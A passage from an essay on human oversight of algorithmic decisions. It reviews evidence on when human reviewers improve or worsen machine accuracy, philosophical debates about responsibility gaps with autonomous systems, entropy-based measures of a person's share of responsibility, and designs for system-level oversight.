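e × r > (1 − e) × f

This reviewer and the machine are equally accurate when the machine's error rate, e, is one in nine, or about 11%. If the machine errs less often than that, this reviewer does more harm than good by acting on every disagreement.

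Counting mistakes this way treats them all as equally bad. If a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud, rejecting a wrong flag prevents four units of harm and rejecting a right one causes one unit. With 50 wrong flags in 1,000, the reviewer then prevents 160 units of harm and causes 95, so the review does more good than harm. With ten wrong flags, the reviewer prevents 32 units and causes 99, so it does more harm than good. How accurate a machine must be before human review does more harm than good therefore depends partly on the value judgement behind the cut-off.

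Reviewers can also reduce errors by overriding the machine only when they have strong evidence. If 50 of 1,000 flags were wrong, a more cautious reviewer who rejected half of the wrong flags but only 1% of the right ones would correct 25 mistakes and introduce about ten. To do this, reviewers have to know which of their disagreements with the machine to trust, and Green and Chen's participants were bad at judging that.

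*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

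The direction depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same kind of help on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
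|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People were only 55% accurate at telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. People who knew birds better than the AI could apparently accept its help on difficult images and overrule it on the ones they recognised. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since the experiments did not test it directly. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

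Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has lasted. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and regularly updated successor from the same research group, finds that people with AI still do better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, and by a wider margin than before (g = −0.35). Results vary widely between studies, so an average cannot predict how a particular office will do.

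In the 2024 analysis, when the AI was better than the people, those who used it did much better than people who worked alone (g = 0.74), but worse than the AI alone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the same analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the evidence does not support this. An office that is legally required to keep a person in the decision can still gain from a better machine, but it should not assume that the person adds accuracy.

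### What the rules take for granted

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and when they discussed research, they usually expressed doubts about it.

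Green identifies three things that the strictest policies expect of overseers and finds each doubtful. Overseers must be free to override the machine, but people often use this freedom badly. They must understand the machine, but explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. They must weigh all the relevant information, but a score draws attention to whatever it measures. In experiments with simulated cases, for example, judges and students who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

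Some of Green's evidence comes from real decisions. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, have tended to overrule risk tools by detaining defendants whom the tools recommended for release. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult such a tool, which recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants. According to Green and Chen, the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. This shows that giving judges a score and the power to ignore it does not guarantee the result that lawmakers wanted. The judges were not necessarily wrong, since a judge may reasonably be less willing than a tool's designers to accept a risk to the public.

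Green also objects that the promise of a human check makes people comfortable with a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if courts may use a score only when it changes nothing, they have no reason to use it. If a court doubts the score's accuracy, a warning to judges won't make it more accurate. Green would rather make agencies justify such a system in public before they adopt it.

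Since the 2022 survey, regulators have become more specific about what a reviewer must do, as the ICO's draft guidance shows, but their rules are not evidence that reviewers can do it.

### Overseers who did better

Some overseers do catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that the screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score it showed was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

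Unlike most of the doctors in the heart-sound trial, the screeners caught a machine's mistakes, and they did so in their ordinary work. They had more information than the doctors because they knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history in the county's records. A low score could therefore look odd beside a long list of earlier reports. They had also done the job before the tool arrived, so they had not yet had much chance to lose the skill.

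The study compared the scores on the screen with the scores the tool should have shown, so it is good evidence that people can notice a malfunction. It does not show that they could improve on the tool when it was working properly.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges make better bail decisions than an algorithm when they override it. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they compared judges who received similar cases more or less at random. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

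The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have. They were also less likely to overreact to a single striking event. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the judges differed, but it fits what happened in Allegheny County. In both places, the people who made good overrides had information about the case that the machine lacked or had got wrong.

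Doctors give a similar reason for overruling AI. Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) found that when cardiologists disagreed with an AI tool, they mostly said it was because the tool could not take account of the patient's history, other illnesses and wider circumstances. This is the doctors' own explanation, and a doctor who was wrong to disagree could give it too. But participants in the heart-sound trial did lack this kind of knowledge, since they knew only the patient's age group and sex, and where on the chest the recording was made.

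Extra information does not guarantee a good override. The judges who did badly presumably saw the defendant and the case file too, and some of what they saw may have misled them. The information has to be relevant to the outcome, and the reviewer needs enough skill and practice to weigh it against the machine's answer.

A reviewer who spots a machine's mistake also has to feel free to act on it. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026), Bettelheim reported research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who fears this may accept a recommendation despite good evidence against it. The same fear could discourage careless overrides, so it doesn't necessarily make the results worse overall, but it makes the doctor's check less independent.

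On this evidence, a human check is most likely to work when reviewers have relevant information that the machine lacks, regularly do the same work themselves, and override only when that information gives them a good reason. It is least likely to work when a reviewer looks at the same data as a more accurate machine and tries to guess where it went wrong. This situation will become more common as machines improve, although they may still lack information about a particular person.

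An organisation can find out which situation it is in. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often they did the reverse. If the benefits office did this and had experts re-examine a sample of the claims, it could estimate r and f for each of its ten reviewers. Some might resemble the best judges, while others might be making the system worse.

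The office can also give its reviewers the kind of information that helped the Allegheny screeners. Much of it is already in the claimants' files, but with 108 seconds for each flag, the reviewers have no time to read the files.

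## Does human responsibility shrink as machine autonomy grows?

A benefits reviewer who has 108 seconds for each flag will sometimes confirm a wrongful suspension. Matthias thought that people become less responsible for what machines do as they lose control over the machines, and this reviewer has lost most of that control. Later philosophers disagree about whether Matthias was right, and some doubt that this loss of responsibility would be bad.

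### Whom to try for a robot's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a pilotless aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft recognizes the surrender but bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whether it would be fair to prosecute the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the aircraft itself.

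The argument runs as follows.

1. A way of fighting is just only if people can normally hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers and the officer are not responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do, because they could neither control nor predict it.
3. It is hard to see how anyone could hold the weapon itself responsible.
4. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

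Sparrow supports the first premise by appealing to respect. If nobody answers for killing enemy soldiers, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and their families never learn who killed them or why. Prosecuting war crimes would also become pointless if there were nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes have no culprit, but objects to weapons whose use typically leaves nobody responsible.

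Requiring an officer to approve every attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expects armies to keep this requirement only for a while. They want autonomous weapons partly because battles are getting faster, and waiting for an officer to approve each shot slows an army down.

The second premise is the weak one, because it relies on two meanings of "autonomous". Sparrow writes that an autonomous agent acts from ends it has in some sense chosen, so nobody else can be responsible for its actions. That is plausible when an adult commits a crime, since we don't put the parents on trial. But a weapon can select targets without human involvement and still have no ends of its own. If it has none, the premise depends on the weapon's unpredictability, which is often a poor excuse. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park cannot predict whom it will attack, but is still to blame. An officer who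 deploys a weapon knowing that it sometimes bombs surrendering soldiers is in a similar position. Sparrow's conclusion is much more plausible if nobody had any reason to suspect that the weapon might do this.

### Four things that can go missing

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias and Sparrow focused on one kind of responsibility, culpability, and overlooked three others. The table applies all four kinds to the benefits office.

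| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | How it could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, because of what one intended, knew or controlled | A family wrongly loses its payment, and everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain their reasons to others | The reviewer cannot tell the claimant why the system flagged the claim |
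| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain itself to a public forum | Parliament asks how the score works, and only a private supplier knows |
| Active responsibility | The duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm | The engineers care only about catching fraud, and nobody sees protecting honest families as their job |

These gaps can occur separately. A manager who knowingly set an impossible daily target may be fully to blame even though nobody can explain the score. The gaps can also occur without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long had the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that each can blame somebody else. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI adds new versions of this problem and makes it more visible.

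One worry about a gap in culpability is that people who can always find an excuse have less incentive to be careful. Another is that victims are less likely to get compensation. A third is that angry people with no proper target may look for a scapegoat.

They also criticise remedies that fix only part of the problem. Better explanations would help the reviewer answer the claimant, but would not make the engineers care about honest families. A compensation scheme could repay a family without anyone telling them what went wrong.

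### Is there a gap at all?

Deborah Johnson, who also criticised Moor's prohibition, argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) that a machine's complexity cannot settle who is responsible for it. She points out that deciding to use a machine nobody understands or controls is separate from deciding whether to hold anyone responsible for what it does, so people who choose to use one need not excuse its makers. Strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control, and some writers think engineers have a similar duty as professionals.

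Johnson also worries that philosophers who treat the responsibility gap as inevitable make it more likely. Developers have less reason to design machines that someone can answer for if everyone expects the gap anyway.

This is a good reply about accountability, which Johnson describes as a relationship where one side owes explanations and the other can question and judge them. Although a society can set up such relationships as it likes, agreeing to blame an engineer does not make the engineer blameworthy. An engineer who took every reasonable precaution may owe the public an explanation and still deserve no blame, so Johnson's argument leaves the culpability gap open.

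Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap, and treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, who have to show both that AI creates gaps and that the gaps matter. Sparrow tries to show that they matter by appealing to respect. This argument is convincing when a weapon kills people, but less so when an office repays a wrongly suspended benefit within days, apologises and corrects the error.

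Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue more directly that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. Sometimes the harm was an accident, so no blame is fitting and there is no gap. In other cases, some person deserves blame indirectly. A drunk driver, for example, may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but had control when deciding to drink. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, list designers, manufacturers and regulators among those who can deserve indirect blame. In the benefits office, an obvious candidate is the manager who gave ten reviewers 2,000 flags a day.

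Whether this refutes Sparrow depends on how a responsibility gap is defined. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich says that a gap occurs when a machine does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, but a normal person who did the same thing would have been. Suppose nobody could have foreseen that the aircraft would bomb the surrendering soldiers. There is a gap by Himmelreich's definition, because a human pilot would have been guilty, but not by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's, under which the deaths are a blameless accident.

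Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since called the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposed splitting it into two more precise ones. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older question about how much resentment and similar reactions matter to responsibility. A death that leaves nobody to resent can seem to leave a gap if responsibility is largely about whom it is fitting to resent, but the gap is much smaller if the purpose of responsibility is mainly to correct mistakes and prevent new ones.

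Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the argument about blame has distracted people from a more practical problem, which they call a control gap. This gap exists when a machine can cause harm but lacks both the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them and any substitute for that ability. This exposes people to unacceptable risks even if it is always clear whom to blame afterwards.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

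Even if nobody is to blame for a harm, someone might choose to answer for it. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether people can fill them simply by saying the right words, as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. He rejects the proposal that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He proposes instead that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, even after it has happened.

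The more modest proposal is easier to believe. A manager who tells a family "I will answer for this" has taken on a duty to find out what happened and explain it to them, even though saying "blame me" cannot make an innocent manager guilty. However, managers can decline to take on this duty, and those with the most to explain have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

Goetze, in a paper published the same year, argues that the people who build autonomous systems already have a vicarious responsibility for them, whether or not they volunteer for it. Vicarious responsibility is responsibility for something they did not do themselves, and he calls the connection behind it "moral entanglement". A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window is in a similar position. The parent did nothing wrong, but ought to apologise and pay for the glass. Software has many more people behind it than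 a child has parents, so it is harder to say which of them should make amends.

### Could a gap be a good thing?

Some philosophers think we should occasionally be glad that nobody is responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, starts from choices in which every option seriously wrongs someone, such as a doctor's choice between two dying patients when there is only one ventilator. People cope by pretending the choice was not tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Danaher argues that a machine lets people pass the choice on without burdening another person.

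But someone has to choose the rule the machine uses to allocate ventilators, and that choice can be tragic too. A hospital committee that decides months earlier, without knowing the patients, probably suffers less than a doctor who has to choose at the bedside. The machine would reduce the burden of responsibility but not remove it.

*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) extends the argument to ordinary decisions. In its main example, a government can use either officials or an AI system to decide who qualifies for financial aid, and both make the same kinds of mistakes equally often. Most people would choose the officials, so that somebody is responsible when a family wrongly gets nothing. Munch and colleagues reply that the officials' responsibility is also a reason to choose the machine, because being responsible for wrongdoing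 is bad for the wrongdoer.

Part of the harm that wrongdoing does to the wrongdoer consists of punishment, blame and guilt. To show that there is more to it, Munch and colleagues describe a fight between two young women, Anna and Dora, who are both injured and remember nothing. One attacked the other, who defended herself. The security video is ruined, so nobody will ever know who the attacker was. Anna's parents still have reason to hope that it was not their daughter, even though she would never be punished or feel guilty if it was. Munch and colleagues conclude that doing wrong makes a person's life worse even if it has no further consequences.

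The example is persuasive, but they conclude only that there is some reason to welcome gaps, which other reasons may outweigh. They also assume that the officials and the machine are equally accurate. If officials are careful partly because they fear blame, removing it could lead to more mistakes. Removing blame also gives the official peace of mind but leaves the wronged family with no one to hold responsible.

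The argument also assumes that choosing the machine creates a responsibility gap. But a government that knows the system's error rate is as responsible for accepting the errors as the benefits office is, and has only moved responsibility from its officials to a minister.

### Measuring a person's share

These philosophers mostly argue about whether people are responsible, not about how much. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to measure a person's share. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone knows it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is

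H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to find out. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

Let Z be the outcome, such as whether the office suspends a payment, and let Y be everything the machine has worked out about the case. The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

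Douer and Meyer express the person's share of responsibility as a fraction. The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the case, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's output. They attribute that remaining uncertainty to the person. The share is 0 if the output determines the outcome and 1 if the output gives no information about it.

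Suppose a machine recommends suspending half the claims and paying the other half, and a reviewer makes the final decision. The table gives the scores of four reviewers.

| What the reviewer does | H(Z) | H(Z given Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses a random tenth of the recommendations | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

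For the reviewer who reverses a tenth of the recommendations, the outcome matches the recommendation with probability 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty about the outcome is −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Half of all claims still end in suspension, so the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), stays at 1 bit.

These scores do not measure moral responsibility. The reviewer who tosses a coin treats claimants outrageously and gets the highest score, but the score is not what makes the behaviour blameworthy. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on every file, and agrees each time because the machine is right, scores 0, as does one who clicks "approve" without looking. They differ in care and knowledge, which matter a great deal for praise and blame but are not part of the formula.

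The score also differs from causal responsibility in the everyday sense. If a payment stops only when the reviewer approves the suspension, the reviewer helps to cause every suspension, even with a score of 0. Douer and Meyer discuss an older measure that reflects this by giving a person 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's action would have made a difference. The approving reviewer gets 1, because refusing alone would have prevented the suspension. If two reviewers had approved and either approval was enough, each would get ½. That measure applies to one known past event, whereas Douer and Meyer want to help designers predict a person's average influence over many future cases.

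The result also depends heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose the benefits office has 20,000 claims a day, flags 2,000 and suspends only flagged claims, and its reviewers confirm 98% of the flags. Over all 20,000 claims, the reviewers' share is about 0.03. Over the flagged claims alone, it is 1, because the machine gives the same recommendation every time and all the variation comes from the reviewers. This assumes that the reviewers see the flag but no numerical score. An office that wanted to exaggerate its reviewers' influence could report the second figure.

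### What makes the share shrink

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless look-alikes, with an operator who has the final say. The operator has separate information, knows how accurate the machine is, and combines that information perfectly with the machine's classification. In this model, the operator's share of responsibility falls as the machine improves. It drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from look-alikes, and is close to zero once the machine is more than three times as good. When the operator and machine are equally good, the operator's share is roughly 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor.

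The operator's share of the decision depends on how operator and machine weigh the possible errors, as well as on which is more accurate. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the operator's share is under 10% if both weigh the errors the same way. It rises to between 40% and 50% if one of them requires evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does before firing. An operator who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed will overrule even a very accurate machine. People can therefore keep a large share of a decision when their value judgement differs from the one in the software, although the operator will then hit fewer real targets.

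The model gives the same score to an operator who has to approve each attack and one who can only cancel it, because Douer and Meyer leave out time and assume that the operator always makes a decision. In the benefits office's midnight arrangement, most suspensions take effect before anyone opens the file, so being able to cancel a suspension is far from equal to having to approve it. But the model does support their warning that an operator with nothing to add to an accurate machine has almost no influence, even in the loop.

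### The dairy operator

People may blame an operator for an accident even if the operator's ResQu score is zero. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk.

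About 99.975% of the alerts are correct. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. That sounds useful, but correct alerts are so common that even when an operator believes there is still milk in the tank, the probability that it is empty is 99.775%. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, while walking over to check an empty one costs 750 in lost time. For an operator who has doubts, the expected costs are

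- flushing: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels
- checking: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

The operator should therefore always obey the alert, which makes the ResQu score zero.

The researchers then asked five people with different jobs at the factory about a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and destroyed 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held him fully or largely responsible. Douer and colleagues compare this with a well-known tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation.

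Five answers from one factory are weak evidence of how common such blame is. The operator's critics also had a reasonable objection. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank only half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts four hours. Several critics thought the operator should have asked him. The calculation compares flushing only with a 15-minute trip to the tank and omits a quick call to the supervisor. If a call costs less than about 11 shekels and settles the question, a doubtful operator should make it. The score of zero therefore depends partly on which options the researchers included. It is also an average over all alerts, whereas the supervisor was judging what the operator did on one morning.

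### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a proof that beyond a certain level of machine autonomy, nobody can divide responsibility acceptably among the participants. They consider groups of people and AI agents and give each participant a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. The shares have to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only participants whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
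- **Foreseeability:** a participant's share cannot be larger than the probability they could have given to that type of outcome, based on what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to feedback loops that include both people and AI. The benefits office has such a loop if its software learns from the reviewers' decisions and the reviewers rely on the software's flags. If information flows only from the software to the reviewers, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the software is.

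Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Call the lowest product in the loop Λ. They argue that for some outcomes of the loop, no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability axiom, no share can then be above 1 − Λ either. If the smallest loop has |C_min| participants, their shares add up to at most

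|C_min| × (1 − Λ)

Completeness requires a total of 1, and attributability prevents anyone outside the loop from making up the difference. The axioms therefore conflict when

Λ > 1 − 1 / |C_min|

This threshold is the "Accountability Horizon". For a loop of one doctor and two AI agents, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each participant can have at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves a tenth of it with nobody. In the paper's two imaginary examples, a hospital is far below the threshold, at 0.175, and a trading firm is just below it, at 0.62. The proof does not need the non-vacuity axiom.

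Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems on a computer, and all of them behaved as the theorem predicted. But they calculated the missing responsibility with the formula from the proof, so agreement was to be expected. They say the test checks only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured Λ in a real organisation.

The foreseeability axiom is very hard to accept, because it treats a probability as a limit on blame. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so under the axiom his share of the responsibility cannot be more than one sixth. Nobody else did anything, so the other five sixths belongs to no one. The axioms conflict here even though there is no AI or feedback loop and it is clear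 who is responsible.

The link between autonomy and foresight is also doubtful. People may be almost certain what type of outcome a machine will produce even when they cannot predict what it will do in a particular case. Everyone in the benefits office can know that the system will flag some honest families tomorrow, even though nobody knows which ones. The probability of that outcome stays close to 1 however autonomous the software is. The limit on the shares therefore depends at least as much on how likely the outcome was as on how autonomous the machine is.

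The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two participants to 0.9 for ten. An organisation could get back below it by adding participants until everyone's share is small, but that would recreate the problem of many hands. Machines can also hold shares. If only people could, a loop with one person in it would violate the axioms as soon as Λ rose above zero.

The law does not depend on these axioms. Under strict liability, a company can owe the full amount for a harm it had no particular reason to expect. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of several defendants, who then divide the cost among themselves. The Florida jury did divide responsibility into shares that added up to 100%, but it could assign Tesla 33% without finding that Tesla could have foreseen the crash with that probability.

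Tibebu and Shemtaga concede part of this. They mention joint and several liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility above the threshold, and they accept that the conflict disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. So even if the proof were sound, it would concern how responsibility is divided among individuals and would not show that a court is unable to make somebody pay.

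### How responsible do overseers feel?

The delivery-drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested whether people feel less responsible as a machine takes over more of their choices. The 274 participants watched ten videos of drone flights. In each one, something went wrong and they had up to seven seconds to choose from a list of six actions. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. The right action was always available in the first nine flights, but every action in the tenth led to a crash, so that everybody experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

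People who could select only one action felt clearly less responsible than those with more options. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. But there was no significant difference between people with two, four and six options. In this experiment, felt responsibility dropped when people no longer had a real choice, rather than shrinking steadily as the machine did more.

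Safety followed the same pattern. People given one option made better decisions than everyone else, while cutting the list from six options to four or two made no significant difference. So the only restriction that improved decisions was also the only one that made people feel less responsible. All participants could reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Participants with fewer options did not hold the developer more responsible. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change, but its detailed results include a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six.

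The participants were amateurs, no real drone could crash, and the ratings measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. The researchers warn that a designer could keep overseers feeling responsible by leaving them a pseudo-choice, such as one between a sensible action and one that nobody would pick. The benefits reviewer who sees only a name and a score may likewise feel responsible for a suspension they had no way to judge.

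## What can people oversee when they cannot check every decision?

The ten reviewers in the benefits office can properly examine 240 of the 2,000 flags that arrive each day. They cannot judge the other 1,760, however responsible they feel for them. But people can still affect those decisions through system-level oversight, by deciding in advance what the software may do, watching for problems while it runs, and looking for mistakes afterwards.

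### Before the system runs

Choices people make before switching the software on apply to every later case, so they take very little effort per decision. Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 might take one meeting, and it changes what happens to thousands of families. Managers can also set automatic limits, for example by having the software halt all suspensions if it flags twice the usual number of claims in a day.

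Green, who found that laws mostly assume, without evidence, that human oversight works, proposes making agencies justify using an algorithm at all. Under this proposal, called institutional oversight, an agency first writes a report arguing that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it effectively. The public or an elected body must then approve the report before the agency may use the system.

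Some uses would fail immediately because they cross a "red line". Green puts police facial recognition in this group because better accuracy would not remove the objection to it. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the task, and outsiders can inspect its code and data. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. They should also decide alone when only one of these conditions holds, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

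A tested program could therefore pay undisputed claims. Suspending a payment for suspected fraud needs much more discretion, so the benefits office would have to show that its reviewers decide better with the score than without it. Green would test this first in quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then on real reviewers, and would keep monitoring the reviewers after launch. If the office tested its reviewers with 108 seconds per flag, it might well discover the problem before suspending anyone's payments.

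Liu and Xu instead sort decisions by risk and would leave every high-risk decision to a person. Under Green's more flexible scheme, a machine could make a high-stakes decision that needed little discretion if the machine had passed strict enough tests.

Justifying a system in advance could take months, which delays good systems as well as bad ones. If the old method makes more mistakes than the new one, people keep suffering from those mistakes while they wait. Advance approval also misses problems nobody anticipated and changes the supplier makes later.

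### Control from a distance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people can control a machine from far away and long before it acts, provided that the system meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold instead that people control such a weapon only if an operator decides on each attack shortly before it happens.

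Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A system can have a good record without doing this. In one of their examples, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and makes no mistakes. But most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the program relied only on the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud system could similarly learn to flag untidy records instead of dishonesty. The office can check for this by changing one fact in a test claim. The score should fall if the change is to add an employer's letter that explains the wages, and stay the same if the change is to the claimant's street.

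The people whose reasons the system tracks can be designers or legislators rather than operators. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack still has it under control, even though the commander's reasons are wrong. Tracking is easier in simpler surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists. A benefits office could similarly collect wage records every month, so that its software rarely has to estimate monthly wages from an annual total.

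Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap when programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but expect commanders to answer for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits office would have a similar gap if only the supplier's engineers knew that the score handles seasonal work badly, and only the office's manager expected to answer for the suspensions. Training the manager might close the gap, but putting the manager's name on a policy document would not.

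Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that both conditions face a problem because reasons do not always favour a single course of action. The benefits office faces this problem when it sets its cut-off. One sensible official might think a wrongful stop three times as bad as a missed fraud, and another might think it five times as bad. The first would suspend claims above a fraud probability of 0.75 and the second above about 0.83, so only the first would suspend a claim scored 0.8. Telling the software to track the relevant reasons does not settle which official is right.

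### While the system runs

People overseeing many machine decisions tend to try to check them all in order. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had marked students' tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline marks or working out where the AI was likely to be too generous. These are participants' impressions of a short exercise, so they are better evidence of which approaches overseers will tolerate than of which catch the most mistakes.

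A machine can also help choose which cases people decide. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the machine proposes a set of possible answers that includes the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer takes effect, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set.

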